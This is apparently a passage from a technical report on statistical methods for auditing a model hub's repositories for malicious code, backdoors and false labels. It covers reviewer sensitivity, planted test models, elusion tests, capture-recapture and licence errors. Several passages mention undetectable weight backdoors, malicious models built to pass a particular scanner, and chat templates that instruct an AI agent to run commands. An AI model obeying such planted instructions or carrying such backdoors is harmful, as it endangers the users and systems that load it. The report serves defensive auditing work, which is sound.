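P(no findings) ≈ (1 − Se × n/N)^M.

Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives this formula for infected animals in a herd. Setting it to 5% for a small sample from a large hub gives the 95% upper limit on prevalence:

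p ≈ 3/(n × Se).

This is the rule of three divided by the sensitivity. A reviewer who recognises half of all hazards gets the same limit from 10,000 reviews as a perfect reviewer gets from 5,000. The table applies the correction to the hub of 3,273,389 repositories. It includes sensitivities of 56% and 29% because, in tests by Ali and Case, PickleScan detected 56% of 41 malicious models and ModelScan detected 29%.

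| Sensitivity | Hazards excluded by 10,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to exclude 980 hazards | Hazards excluded by a clean review of the whole hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 980 or more | 10,000 | 1 or more |
| 90% | 1,090 or more | 11,100 | 2 or more |
| 56% | 1,750 or more | 17,900 | 4 or more |
| 29% | 3,380 or more | 34,500 | 9 or more |
| 0% | no limit | no number is enough | no limit |

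### When more reviews cannot compensate

Extra reviews make up for low sensitivity as long as there are many hazards to find. When there are only a few, reviewers can run out of repositories before they reach the usual 95% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the hub holds five hazards and an inspection with 29% sensitivity covers every repository. The inspection misses each hazard with probability 0.71, so it misses all five with probability 0.71^5, or 18%, and finds at least one only 82% of the time. Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* describes a program that stops with an error message in such cases, because even testing the entire population would not be sufficient.

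The 82% also depends on the misses being independent. If one uploader hid all five hazards with the same trick, a scanner would probably catch all of them or none, and the chance of finding any would be closer to 29%. Rerunning the same scanner would produce the same results, so only a different or better inspection would help.

If sensitivity is zero, the formula gives a 100% chance of a clean sample for any number of hazards, so a clean sample is no evidence of how many hazards the repository contains. This applies to the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, and in practice to any type of hazard the reviewers' tools cannot detect.

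### Estimating prevalence from flags

Reviewers who want an estimate of prevalence also have to allow for false alarms. The share of repositories they flag, f, consists of hazards they recognise and harmless repositories they flag by mistake. With prevalence p and specificity Sp,

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives f = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

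p = (f + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after Rogan and Gladen, who described it in a 1978 paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the test is then as likely to flag a harmless case as a hazardous one.

Suppose reviewers flag 510 of 10,000 repositories, or 5.1%, and their sensitivity is 90%. If specificity is 95%, the estimated prevalence is 0.001/0.85, or 0.12%, which is about 3,850 hazards on the hub. If specificity is 95.5%, the estimate is 0.70%, or about 23,000 hazards. If it is 94.5%, the estimate is −0.47%.

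A negative prevalence estimate means the inputs are inconsistent. At a specificity of 94.5%, reviewers would flag about 5.5% of the repositories in a hub with no hazards, which is a larger share than they flagged in the sample. The assumed specificity may be wrong, or the sample may by chance contain fewer false alarms than usual. Reporting the estimate as zero would hide this inconsistency.

Measuring specificity accurately enough takes many inspections. If reviewers had estimated the 95% specificity by inspecting 1,000 models known to be harmless, the standard error of the prevalence estimate would be about 0.85 percentage points, seven times the estimate of 0.12%. Nearly all of that uncertainty would come from the specificity. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered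 the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance came from the specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

### Confirming every flag

The simplest remedy is to investigate every flag until reviewers know whether the repository is a hazard. If they never mistake a false alarm for a hazard, specificity is 100% and the estimator becomes the number of confirmed hazards divided by n × Se. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that animal health surveys usually assume perfect specificity for this reason. They add that the assumption may not be reasonable without confirmatory tests.

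Surveys can instead allow a certain number of unconfirmed positives, called the cut-point. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes how Cameron and Baldock's method sets this number. For a hub, this approach takes far more reviews than confirming every flag. With 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, reviewers would need about 7,700 reviews and a cut-point of 416 flags to have a 95% chance of passing a hub without hazards and only a 5% chance of passing one with 1% prevalence. If they confirmed every flag and found no hazards, 332 reviews would be enough to exclude a prevalence of 1%, and they would have about 17 false alarms to investigate.

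The cut-point also depends on the assumed specificity. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns that underestimating specificity can lead officials to declare a region free of disease when it is not, because they dismiss real cases as false alarms. In the hub example, if the true specificity were 95.5% instead of the assumed 95%, a hub with 1% prevalence would pass nearly 60% of the time instead of 5%.

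Confirmation can also miss hazards. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service (APHIS), notes that a procedure with near-perfect specificity will have lower sensitivity. If a first inspection flags 90% of hazards and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the whole procedure detects 81%. After 10,000 clean reviews, the limit on the hub would then be about 1,210 hazards instead of 1,090. The sensitivity in the formula therefore has to describe the whole procedure, from opening the files to the final verdict.

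Some flags cannot be resolved, such as the one on the toxic-comment classifier that Zeng and colleagues suspected of having a backdoor. The cautious rule for an upper limit is to count each unresolved flag as a hazard, similar to how auditors treat missing paperwork.

### People miss rare targets

Sensitivity measured in a training exercise can overstate the share of hazards reviewers will recognise at work, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on it, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Later experiments found the effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

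If a hub's reviewers missed hazards at the same rates, the limit after 10,000 clean reviews would be about 1,050 hazards with the rate from the exercise and 1,400 with the rate for rare targets.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

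The average shift may be an overestimate. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. But reviewers on a hub could be affected more, because the shift grew with the difference in prevalence and hazards on a hub are much rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%.

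At Ali and Case's rate of 390 malicious models per million uploads, a reviewer spending ten minutes on each repository would encounter one about every 430 hours, or almost 11 working weeks. Even breast cancer screening has a much higher rate, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

These experiments tested visual search, usually for a few seconds per image. Reading code is slower and more methodical, and a checklist or an automated test may partly prevent the effect. Boredom probably affects both tasks. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewing body should therefore measure sensitivity during ordinary work.

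### Planted test models

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers miss hazards is to plant known hazards in their queue. Airports do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately when they have found a planted image, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

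A hub's reviewers could receive planted models through a private copy of the queue, so the public cannot download them. The planted repositories would need believable names, upload histories and download counts, or reviewers would learn to identify them by those details rather than by the hazard. The reviewing body should exclude planted models from both the sample size and the count of findings.

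If reviewers find all of 59 planted hazards, the reviewing body can say with 95% confidence that their sensitivity to hazards of that kind is at least 95%. If they find 45 of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 90% and the lower limit is 80%. Both calculations treat the planted models as independent. Five versions each of ten attacks provide less information than 50 different attacks, because a reviewer who misses one version will probably miss the others. Stevenson gives a correction for animals from the same herd that also works here. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same attack, the effective sample size is 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17.

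Planting known targets also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images, and students found it more often when the researchers mixed 50 extra images with a known T among 250 ordinary ones. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, planting raised the detection rate on ordinary images from 68% to 76%. Further tests suggested that planting helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

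This is useful for a hub, but it means that the measured sensitivity applies only while planting continues. Reviewers' sensitivity may drop if planting stops after a training period. Sixty planted models among 10,000 new uploads would outnumber the expected malicious models by about 15 to one, so the reviewing body should plant at the same rate throughout the sample it intends to certify.

The benefit also did not spread to other targets. When Becker and colleagues had people search for the letters T and O but planted only one of them, they got no better at detecting the other. Reviewers who often see planted pickle exploits may get better at finding those but no better at noticing a malicious chat template.

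### Blind second review and adjudication

A second reviewer can inspect some of the same repositories without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. If the two disagree, an adjudicator with more time and better tools decides. The second reviewer should also receive repositories that the first reviewer cleared, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses.

A second review gives little information about sensitivity to rare hazards. At Ali and Case's rate, 1,000 random uploads would include 0.4 malicious models on average. A second review is more useful for common faults, such as wrong licences, and for checking whether reviewers apply a definition in the same way. It also cannot reveal hazards that both reviewers missed, although capture-recapture methods try to estimate their number from the overlap between the two sets of findings.

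It is unclear whether a second reviewer makes up for the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the effect and another in which it did not.

Adjudicators make mistakes too, especially about backdoors and prohibited behaviour. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains the statistical models epidemiologists use when no test is fully reliable. These models treat the true status of each case as unknown. But Meletis and colleagues warn that if investigators guess the error rates they enter in such a model, it may estimate the prevalence of a different category from the one they defined.

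### Carrying uncertain sensitivity into the limit

A sensitivity measured on 50 planted models is only an estimate. One common way to allow for this, used by Green, is to represent sensitivity by a beta distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and average over it. If reviewers detected 45 of the 50 planted models, averaging barely changes the limit of 1,090 hazards after 10,000 clean reviews. The other common way, which Green suggests for cautious users, is to take a low value from the distribution, such as the 5th percentile. Here that value is about 80%, which gives a limit of about 1,220 hazards.

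The second method combines a statement about the reviewers with one about the sample. Setting each at 97.5% confidence keeps the chance that either is wrong to at most 5% and raises the limit to about 1,540.

European food safety experts followed the cautious approach when Slovenia applied to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats. EU rules require a country to test enough animals each year to be 95% confident of detecting the disease if more than 0.1% are infected. Di Piazza, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised*, ran 100,000 simulations, each with a test sensitivity drawn from a beta distribution. Slovenia passed for a given year only if the 5th percentile of the simulated chances of detection was at least 95%.

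The sensitivity distribution came from a laboratory evaluation in which the test detected 245 of 246 infected samples, or 99.6%. In three studies of infected goat herds, however, the tests detected only 47%, 53% and 64% of cases. The tests detect an abnormal protein in the brainstem, and early in the disease the protein may be confined to a small area that the sample misses. Di Piazza and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with sensitivities from 90% down to 50%. Slovenia passed in every year from 2016 to 2023 if sensitivity was at least 90%, but only in 2016, 2021 and 2023 if it was 80%.

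The result for 2022 was close, based on a simplified calculation that ignores differences in risk between groups of animals. Slovenia tested 3,101 of 9,688 animals. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that population would contain 9.7 cases. The chance of detecting at least one would be about 96% with a test sensitivity of 90%, 94% with 80% and 82% with 50%.

The beta distribution accounted for chance variation in a test of 246 samples, but not for the greater difficulty of diagnosing infected goats on farms. Planted models have the same weakness, because the reviewing body chooses attacks it knows about and can reproduce, while the hazards that matter most may use methods it has never seen. The difference between laboratory and field results is not always large. For a blood test for lumpy skin disease, a viral disease of cattle, *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a sensitivity of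 83% in experiments, 59% in a first field study in Bulgaria and 75–80% in later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia. The experimental result alone was not enough to predict which field result to expect.

Hub reviewers can narrow the gap between measured and real sensitivity by building planted models from hazards that scanners missed and people later discovered, and by asking outsiders to design some of the attacks. These planted models still leave out attacks that nobody has discovered. A certificate for a clean sample of 10,000 could therefore give the limit at the sensitivity measured on planted models, along with the limits that would apply if real sensitivity were only 56% (1,750 hazards) or 29% (3,380 hazards).

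## Estimating the hazards that every scanner missed

Planted models measure how well an inspection finds the attacks that a reviewing body thought to plant. To learn how many real hazards the scanners missed, reviewers need evidence about repositories that no scanner flagged, which they can't get by confirming flags.

In a cross-check, Ali and Case ran four static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of these, and manual inspection confirmed that 8 were malicious. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' denylists for harmless purposes. The scanners' combined precision, the share of flagged models that are hazards, was therefore 8 in 565, or 1.4%. Hazards among the 9,435 unflagged models would not change that figure, but they would lower the scanners' combined sensitivity, the share of all hazards that were flagged. Sensitivity would be 100% if the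 unflagged models contained no hazards and 7% if they contained a hundred.

### Sampling the unflagged pile

Lawyers have a similar problem in electronic discovery, where a party to a lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read. The party searches by keyword or with software, and its opponent wants to know what the search missed. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. According to ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size*, elusion tests are increasingly used alongside, or even instead of, older checks that sample the whole collection, partly because those checks require reading too many documents when relevant ones are rare.

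One such test came from a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck. According to the decision on FindLaw, the company Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of its 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That is an elusion rate of 0.08%, which projects to about 490 missed documents, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,550. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the search found. The search would have caught about 95% of them if it had found 10,000, but only about half if it had found 500. As Lee and Podolny point out in *Don't be afraid of the known unknown*, the same low elusion rate can be reassuring in one case and a reason to change the search in another.

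The discarded set in that case also included documents that lawyers had read and judged irrelevant, according to the law firm Sidley. Doing the same on a hub would mean adding the 557 cleared models to the unflagged pile, so that the sample also tests the decisions of the people who cleared them.

Suppose reviewers draw 1,000 of the 9,435 unflagged models at random, recognise every hazard they open, and find none. The exact calculation for a clean sample gives this result a probability of 4.8% if 27 hazards remain and 5.4% if 26 remain. The 95% upper confidence limit is therefore 26 remaining hazards. The scanners found 8, so the corresponding lower limit on their combined sensitivity is 8/(8 + 26), or about 24%. If the sample had contained one hazard, scaling up from it would give an estimate of 9.4 hazards among the unflagged models and a combined sensitivity of about 46%.

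Showing a higher sensitivity in this subset takes many more clean reviews:

| Combined sensitivity shown | Hazards that could remain | Clean reviews needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 26 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 50% | 8 | 2,670 | 445 |
| 80% | 2 | 5,960 | 993 |
| 100% | 0 | 8,964 | 1,494 |

The test is more efficient on a large hub. Suppose the scanners' confirmed finds across all of Hugging Face also came to 8 per 10,000 models. If reviewers then checked 10,000 unflagged models and found no hazards, that would limit the missed hazards to about 3 per 10,000 and show a combined sensitivity of at least about 73%. Checking the flags would take most of the reviewing time. At the subset's rate, there would be about 185,000 flags, which would take 30,800 hours to check, so reviewers would have to sample the flags at random too and allow for the sampling error.

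Ali and Case used GPT-5.5 to check 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared, and it found one malicious model. This was close to an elusion test. If the 10,000 were a random sample of the 105,000 Hugging Face models scanned, ModelShield missed about 10 malicious models and found 40, a sensitivity of roughly 80%. But GPT-5.5 read the same recordings as ModelShield's classifier, so it may have missed some of the same models. In the cross-check, static scanners found three malicious models that ModelShield had missed. Two of those had crashed the software before their malicious code ran, so a recording would have shown little sign of it. Reviewers of unflagged models should use evidence that the scanners didn't have.

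### Comparing what two methods found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed hazards from the overlap between two sets of findings. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a hub has N hazards. One method finds n1 of them, another finds n2, and m hazards are in both sets. If the methods work independently, the second method should find the same share of the first method's hazards as of all hazards:

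m/n1 ≈ n2/N, so N ≈ n1 × n2/m.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Subtracting the hazards that at least one method found leaves the number that both missed:

missed by both ≈ (n1 − m) × (n2 − m)/m.

In the cross-check, the static scanners together found 8 malicious models and ModelShield found 5 of those 8, so n1 is 8 and m is 5. Ali and Case do not state ModelShield's own total for the subset, n2. The table shows the estimate for four assumed values:

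| ModelShield's total (assumed) | Found by at least one method | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 11 | 12.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 13 | 16 | 3 |

Ali and Case's other results suggest that ModelShield's total was 5. When they ran the static scanners on the 41 malicious models from the main scan, Fickling flagged all 19 pickle files and ModelAudit flagged all 22 others, so together they caught everything ModelShield had found. If the 10,000 models were part of the same scan, ModelShield's total in that subset must be 5, and the estimated number of missed hazards is zero. However, Ali and Case also write that ModelShield detected models that no other scanner in the evaluation did, which seems to conflict with these figures.

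An estimate of zero missed hazards looks more certain than it is. The usual variance formula multiplies the number of hazards that only one method found by the number that only the other found. Here one of those numbers is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

A better approach is capture-recapture, which treats ModelShield's finds as a test set for the static scanners. The static scanners flagged 5 out of 5 in the subset, which shows a combined sensitivity of at least 55% at 95% confidence. If they flagged all 41 models, the lower limit would be 93%. The elusion test with 1,000 clean reviews could show only that sensitivity is at least 24%. Capture-recapture gives a higher limit because it assumes that the models ModelShield found are as easy for static scanners to catch as the ones it missed, an assumption the elusion test doesn't need.

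### Shared blind spots and specialisation

If some hazards are hard for both scanners to find, both will mostly find the easy ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If each scanner is good at finding a different kind of hazard, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. In the following invented cases, a hub has 100 hazards and each scanner finds 50.

| Relation between the scanners | Found by both | Found by at least one | Estimated total |
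|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Same blind spots | 41 | 59 | 61 |
| Different specialities | 9 | 91 | 278 |

In the second row, half of the hazards are easy to find and half are hard, and each scanner finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The estimate is that two hazards remain, but the true number is 41. In the third row, one scanner finds 90% of malicious pickle files and 10% of malicious chat templates, while the other does the reverse. The estimate is that 187 hazards remain, but the true number is nine.

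Static scanners and ModelShield, a runtime monitor, probably miss some different hazards and some of the same ones. Ali and Case recommend using both static and runtime analysis because static scanners can flag a file that crashes on loading, while a runtime monitor can catch a dangerous function missing from a denylist. Such differences would raise the estimate of missed hazards. Both methods might also miss a chat template that tells an AI agent to run a command, because the template neither calls a dangerous function nor does anything to the test computer by itself. Shared misses like this would lower the estimate, and the overlap between the two methods' findings doesn't show which effect is larger.

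The choice of attacks also affects the estimate. Many of the 41 malicious models demonstrated how to get past a particular scanner. If an uploader publishes a file only after checking that it passes PickleScan, PickleScan is certain to miss it, however well it detects other malware.

### Using three or more scanners

A third scanner gives some information about dependence, because reviewers can compare how strongly the first two agree on hazards that the third found and on hazards that it missed. Log-linear models, the standard method for several lists, estimate these pairwise dependences. However, they still need an assumption about the hazards that are on no list. The usual one is that there is no highest-order interaction. With three scanners, A, B and C, this means that the association between A and B is equally strong whether or not C found the hazard. The number missed by all three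 is then

missed by all ≈ (found by all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C).

Suppose scanners A, B and C all find the same 20 hazards, each pair finds another 10 that the third misses, and each scanner alone finds 10 more. Together they find 80 hazards, and the formula estimates that they missed 20. Among hazards that C found, the odds ratio between detection by A and detection by B is 2, where 1 would mean no association. The formula assumes the same odds ratio among hazards that C missed. If that ratio were 4, there would be 40 missed hazards, and if it were 1, there would be 10. The 80 known hazards are equally consistent with 10, 20 or 40 missed ones.

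Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that this problem remains with any number of lists. Models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals, and data from the lists cannot be used to choose between them. Researchers often drop further interactions to make the estimate less variable, but this adds assumptions that can bias it by any amount if they are wrong. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if an analyst cannot justify an assumption from knowledge of the subject. A hub's reviewers would have to justify theirs from knowledge of how the scanners work, which seems very difficult for hazards that no scanner has ever found.

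Chao's lower bound aims only to set a minimum. According to *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023), it was designed for populations whose members differ in ways the researcher cannot observe. The formula is

N ≥ n + f1²/(2 × f2),

where n is the number of hazards found, f1 the number that exactly one scanner found, and f2 the number that exactly two found. Many single finds suggest that others escaped entirely. For the two scanners with the same blind spots, the bound is 63, which is correct but far below the true total of 100. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that the bound severely underestimates when members of the population differ greatly. For the two specialised scanners, the formula gives about 465, so it is no longer a lower bound at all. The formula allows for hazards that are harder to find, but not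 for scanners that look for different things.

### Results from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate the defects that inspectors left in a document, and have tested the estimates where they knew the true number. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected separately. The researchers combined the inspectors into simulated teams of different sizes. With small teams, the typical estimate was much too low:

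| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all defects and inspectors as alike | −36% | −28% |
| Lets inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Lets defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues considered a median error above 20% too large to be practical, and found no satisfactory estimator for fewer than four inspectors. Chao's estimators had smaller median errors but were sometimes far off, and one estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number of defects. The version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others gave no estimate for 13% of the teams with fewer than four inspectors, because it can't be calculated when no defect was found by exactly two inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for experienced inspectors in teams of at least four. This method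 extrapolates from how many inspectors found each defect.

They also tried correcting each estimate by the median error on the other documents. With two inspectors, this multiplied the variance of the jackknife estimates by almost four. The correction left badly low estimates still too low and made nearly right ones too high. A hub could not count on last year's error to correct this year's estimate.

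Other studies also found underestimates, though not in every case. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute them to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that arose naturally in student projects, and its estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two. A review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife but that practical experience with the estimates was lacking.

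These results are not encouraging for a hub with two methods and eight confirmed hazards. Adding scanners that use similar denylists would bring the number of lists to four, but the inspections would not be independent. The inspected documents also averaged about one defect per page, whereas the cross-check confirmed fewer than one hazard per thousand models.

### A random sample as the second list

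Epidemiologists can make the two lists independent by design. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. The first list need not be representative, and it can combine several lists. The second, called the anchor stream, is a random sample of the whole population, so being on the first list doesn't change anyone's chance of being drawn.

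The sample also allows a better estimate than the Lincoln-Petersen formula. Researchers keep the known cases as they are and project only the new ones:

total ≈ known cases + new cases in the sample × (people not on the first list / those of them in the sample).

This method is an elusion test with the known cases added back. For the 10,000 models in the cross-check, it gives an estimate of 8 + 0 × 9,435/1,000 = 8 hazards if the sample contains no hazards, and about 17 if it contains one.

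Doerfler and colleagues applied it to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports listed 64 whose cancer had returned. A random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, 12 already known and 19 new. The combined estimate was 161.5 recurrences, with a 95% interval from 130 to 204, so the hospital reports had probably included only about 40%. The Chapman estimator, a version of Lincoln-Petersen that corrects for small samples, gave almost the same total, 159, but a wider interval, from 120 to 263. This estimator relies on the 12 cases in both lists and does not use the 169 sampled patients without a recurrence.

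The difference is greater when cases are rare. In one simulation, 50 of 1,000 people were cases, and the random sample covered 100 people. About two cases would typically appear on both lists. The Chapman estimate averaged 46, and its 95% interval averaged 270 cases wide, more than five times the true number. The combined estimate averaged 50, with an interval about 64 cases wide.

When hazards are few, a hub should therefore prefer a random sample of the unflagged pile and add the confirmed finds. The result may be as weak as "at least 24%", but it doesn't depend on how the scanners relate to each other. Overlap between scanners can still prove that a scanner misses hazards. ModelShield missed three malicious models, and that holds under any assumption. But the fact that it found none that the other scanners missed is little evidence about what every tool missed.

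*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after the first list has closed, so that being selected cannot affect who joins that list. On a model hub, reviewers would finalize the scanners' results, then draw the sample and inspect it without seeing those results.

Both methods count only hazards that somebody can recognise. Doerfler and colleagues assume that the sample classifies every person correctly, which is optimistic even for medical records. Reviewers of the Atlanta sample judged three patients free of recurrence whom an earlier review under the same protocol had counted as cases. If hub reviewers recognised only half of the hazards in their sample of 1,000, about 55 hazards could remain in the unflagged pile instead of 26, and the reviewers could conclude only that the scanners' combined sensitivity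 exceeds about 13%. A backdoor in the weights that neither the scanners nor the reviewers can detect would not add to n1, n2, m or the count from the random sample.

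## Mislabelled models and models with safeguards removed

Malicious code is rare on a model hub, but wrong and missing labels are common, and a modest random sample can measure a common fault well. If a share p of a sample of n repositories has the fault, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when half of the repositories have the fault. Even then, a sample of 400 gives a margin of 4.9 percentage points. Reviewing the sample takes about 67 hours at ten minutes per repository.

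The same sample is almost useless for measuring malware. At Ali and Case's rate of 390 malicious models per million uploads, 400 random uploads would include no malicious models 86% of the time. If a fault affects half of all repositories, a sample of 400 can measure its rate to within 5 percentage points, or a tenth of the rate. Measuring the malware rate with the same relative precision would take about 985,000 reviews.

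The formula applies only to a random sample. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) analysed the 4,023 most downloaded of the 555,755 repositories then on Hugging Face and gave a 2% margin of error at 98% confidence. Because the sample was chosen by downloads, that margin does not apply to the rest of the hub.

### Four kinds of false label

| Kind | Evidence a reviewer needs | What may remain undecidable |
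|---|---|---|
| Impostor identity | The real publisher's files, and proof of who controls the account | Whether the uploader of an unofficial copy meant to deceive |
| Wrong or missing base model | The weights of the model, its listed parent and other likely parents | The parent of a heavily altered model, or one whose parent is not public |
| Changed licence | The licence of every ancestor, and any separate permission | Whether an ancestor's terms legally bind the new model |
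| False or missing claims in the model card | A repeat of the tests the card describes, or the training records | Which data the uploader used, if the records are private |

Reviewers should count missing labels separately from false ones. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the field for a model's base model is optional and unverified. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in for 29.6% of 1,922,385 models, and training datasets listed for 7.1%. Some models with no base listed were trained from scratch, so an empty field is not always an error.

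A complete model card can still be wrong. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) tested community models labelled as fine-tunes of particular base models. One was not built on its stated base, and another had exactly the same text weights as its base.

### Licence errors

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, applied eight automatic rules to the licences of 908,449 Hugging Face models with a declared parent or descendant. At least one rule flagged 55.5% of them, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as an error:

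| What counts as an error | Models flagged | Share | Expected in a random sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight rules | about 503,800 | 55.5% | 222 |
| Missing, unknown or inconsistent licence information | 459,745 | 50.6% | 202 |
| Loss of an ancestor's restrictive terms | 119,898 | 13.2% | 53 |
| Llama 3 licence without an official Llama ancestor | 8,924 | 0.98% | 4 |
| Conflict with an ancestor's GPL-type licence | 267 | 0.03% | 0.1 |

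A sample of 400 would measure the first three rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points. If it contained four models with an unsupported Llama 3 licence, the 95% interval for that rate would be 0.3% to 2.5%. The sample would probably contain no GPL conflicts.

Han and colleagues checked every model in their dataset, so these figures have no sampling error. There is still nonsampling error, because the rules rely on metadata, which doesn't record permission that an uploader obtained privately. The researchers describe the flags as indications of risk, not legal findings. The dataset leaves out models with no declared relatives, which may have different error rates.

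Missing licences are especially common among adapters, small sets of changes that users load on top of a base model. Han and colleagues found no licence on 56.7% of adapters, compared with 4.5% of their base models. Fine-tunes more often carry the wrong licence. In 8% of the links between a fine-tune and its parent, a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licences mostly drift from restrictive to permissive, which suggests that the changes aren't random slips. It also found that the licence for Google's Gemma models most often changes to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which lack its limits on use.

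Ten minutes may be too short to check a licence. One merged model in Han and colleagues' data, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT, has three listed parents but 19 ancestors, and the licence of at least one ancestor prohibits commercial use.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found more than half of the licence fields empty. Among the licence sequences they could trace from parent to child models, 34.8% of the patterns were incompatible. Using software to predict the missing licences raised the figure only to 36.8%. The small rise is weak reassurance about the unlabelled models, because the software was trained on labelled ones and would tend to reproduce their patterns. A predicted licence also doesn't give users any permission that the uploader never gave.

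*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences back to the training data. It followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% included a dataset, model or application with no declared licence. This percentage is not the share of models with a problem, because the chains run through only 5,556 models and many start from the same few datasets. The paper also counted vague entries such as "other" as undeclared, which may overstate the rate, and its sample covers only popular models that disclose their training data.

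One of those models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive Apache-2.0 licence and is used by 1,656 applications. Nine of its 21 training datasets have no declared licence, and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. Whether this makes the model's licence false is partly a legal question. Jewitt and colleagues note that a US court found training on books to be fair use, so a dataset's terms may not always bind a model trained on it. A reviewing body needs to decide in advance whether to check licences as far back as the training data.

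### Base-model errors

Estimates of base-model errors vary even more. *Spanner* (2026) compared the weights of 101 Hugging Face models with those of their listed parents, and two did not match. A few others resembled their listed parent but were closer to a different model. *Spanner* does not confidently identify any of the listings as incorrect. If the 101 models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the mismatch rate would be 0.2% to 7%.

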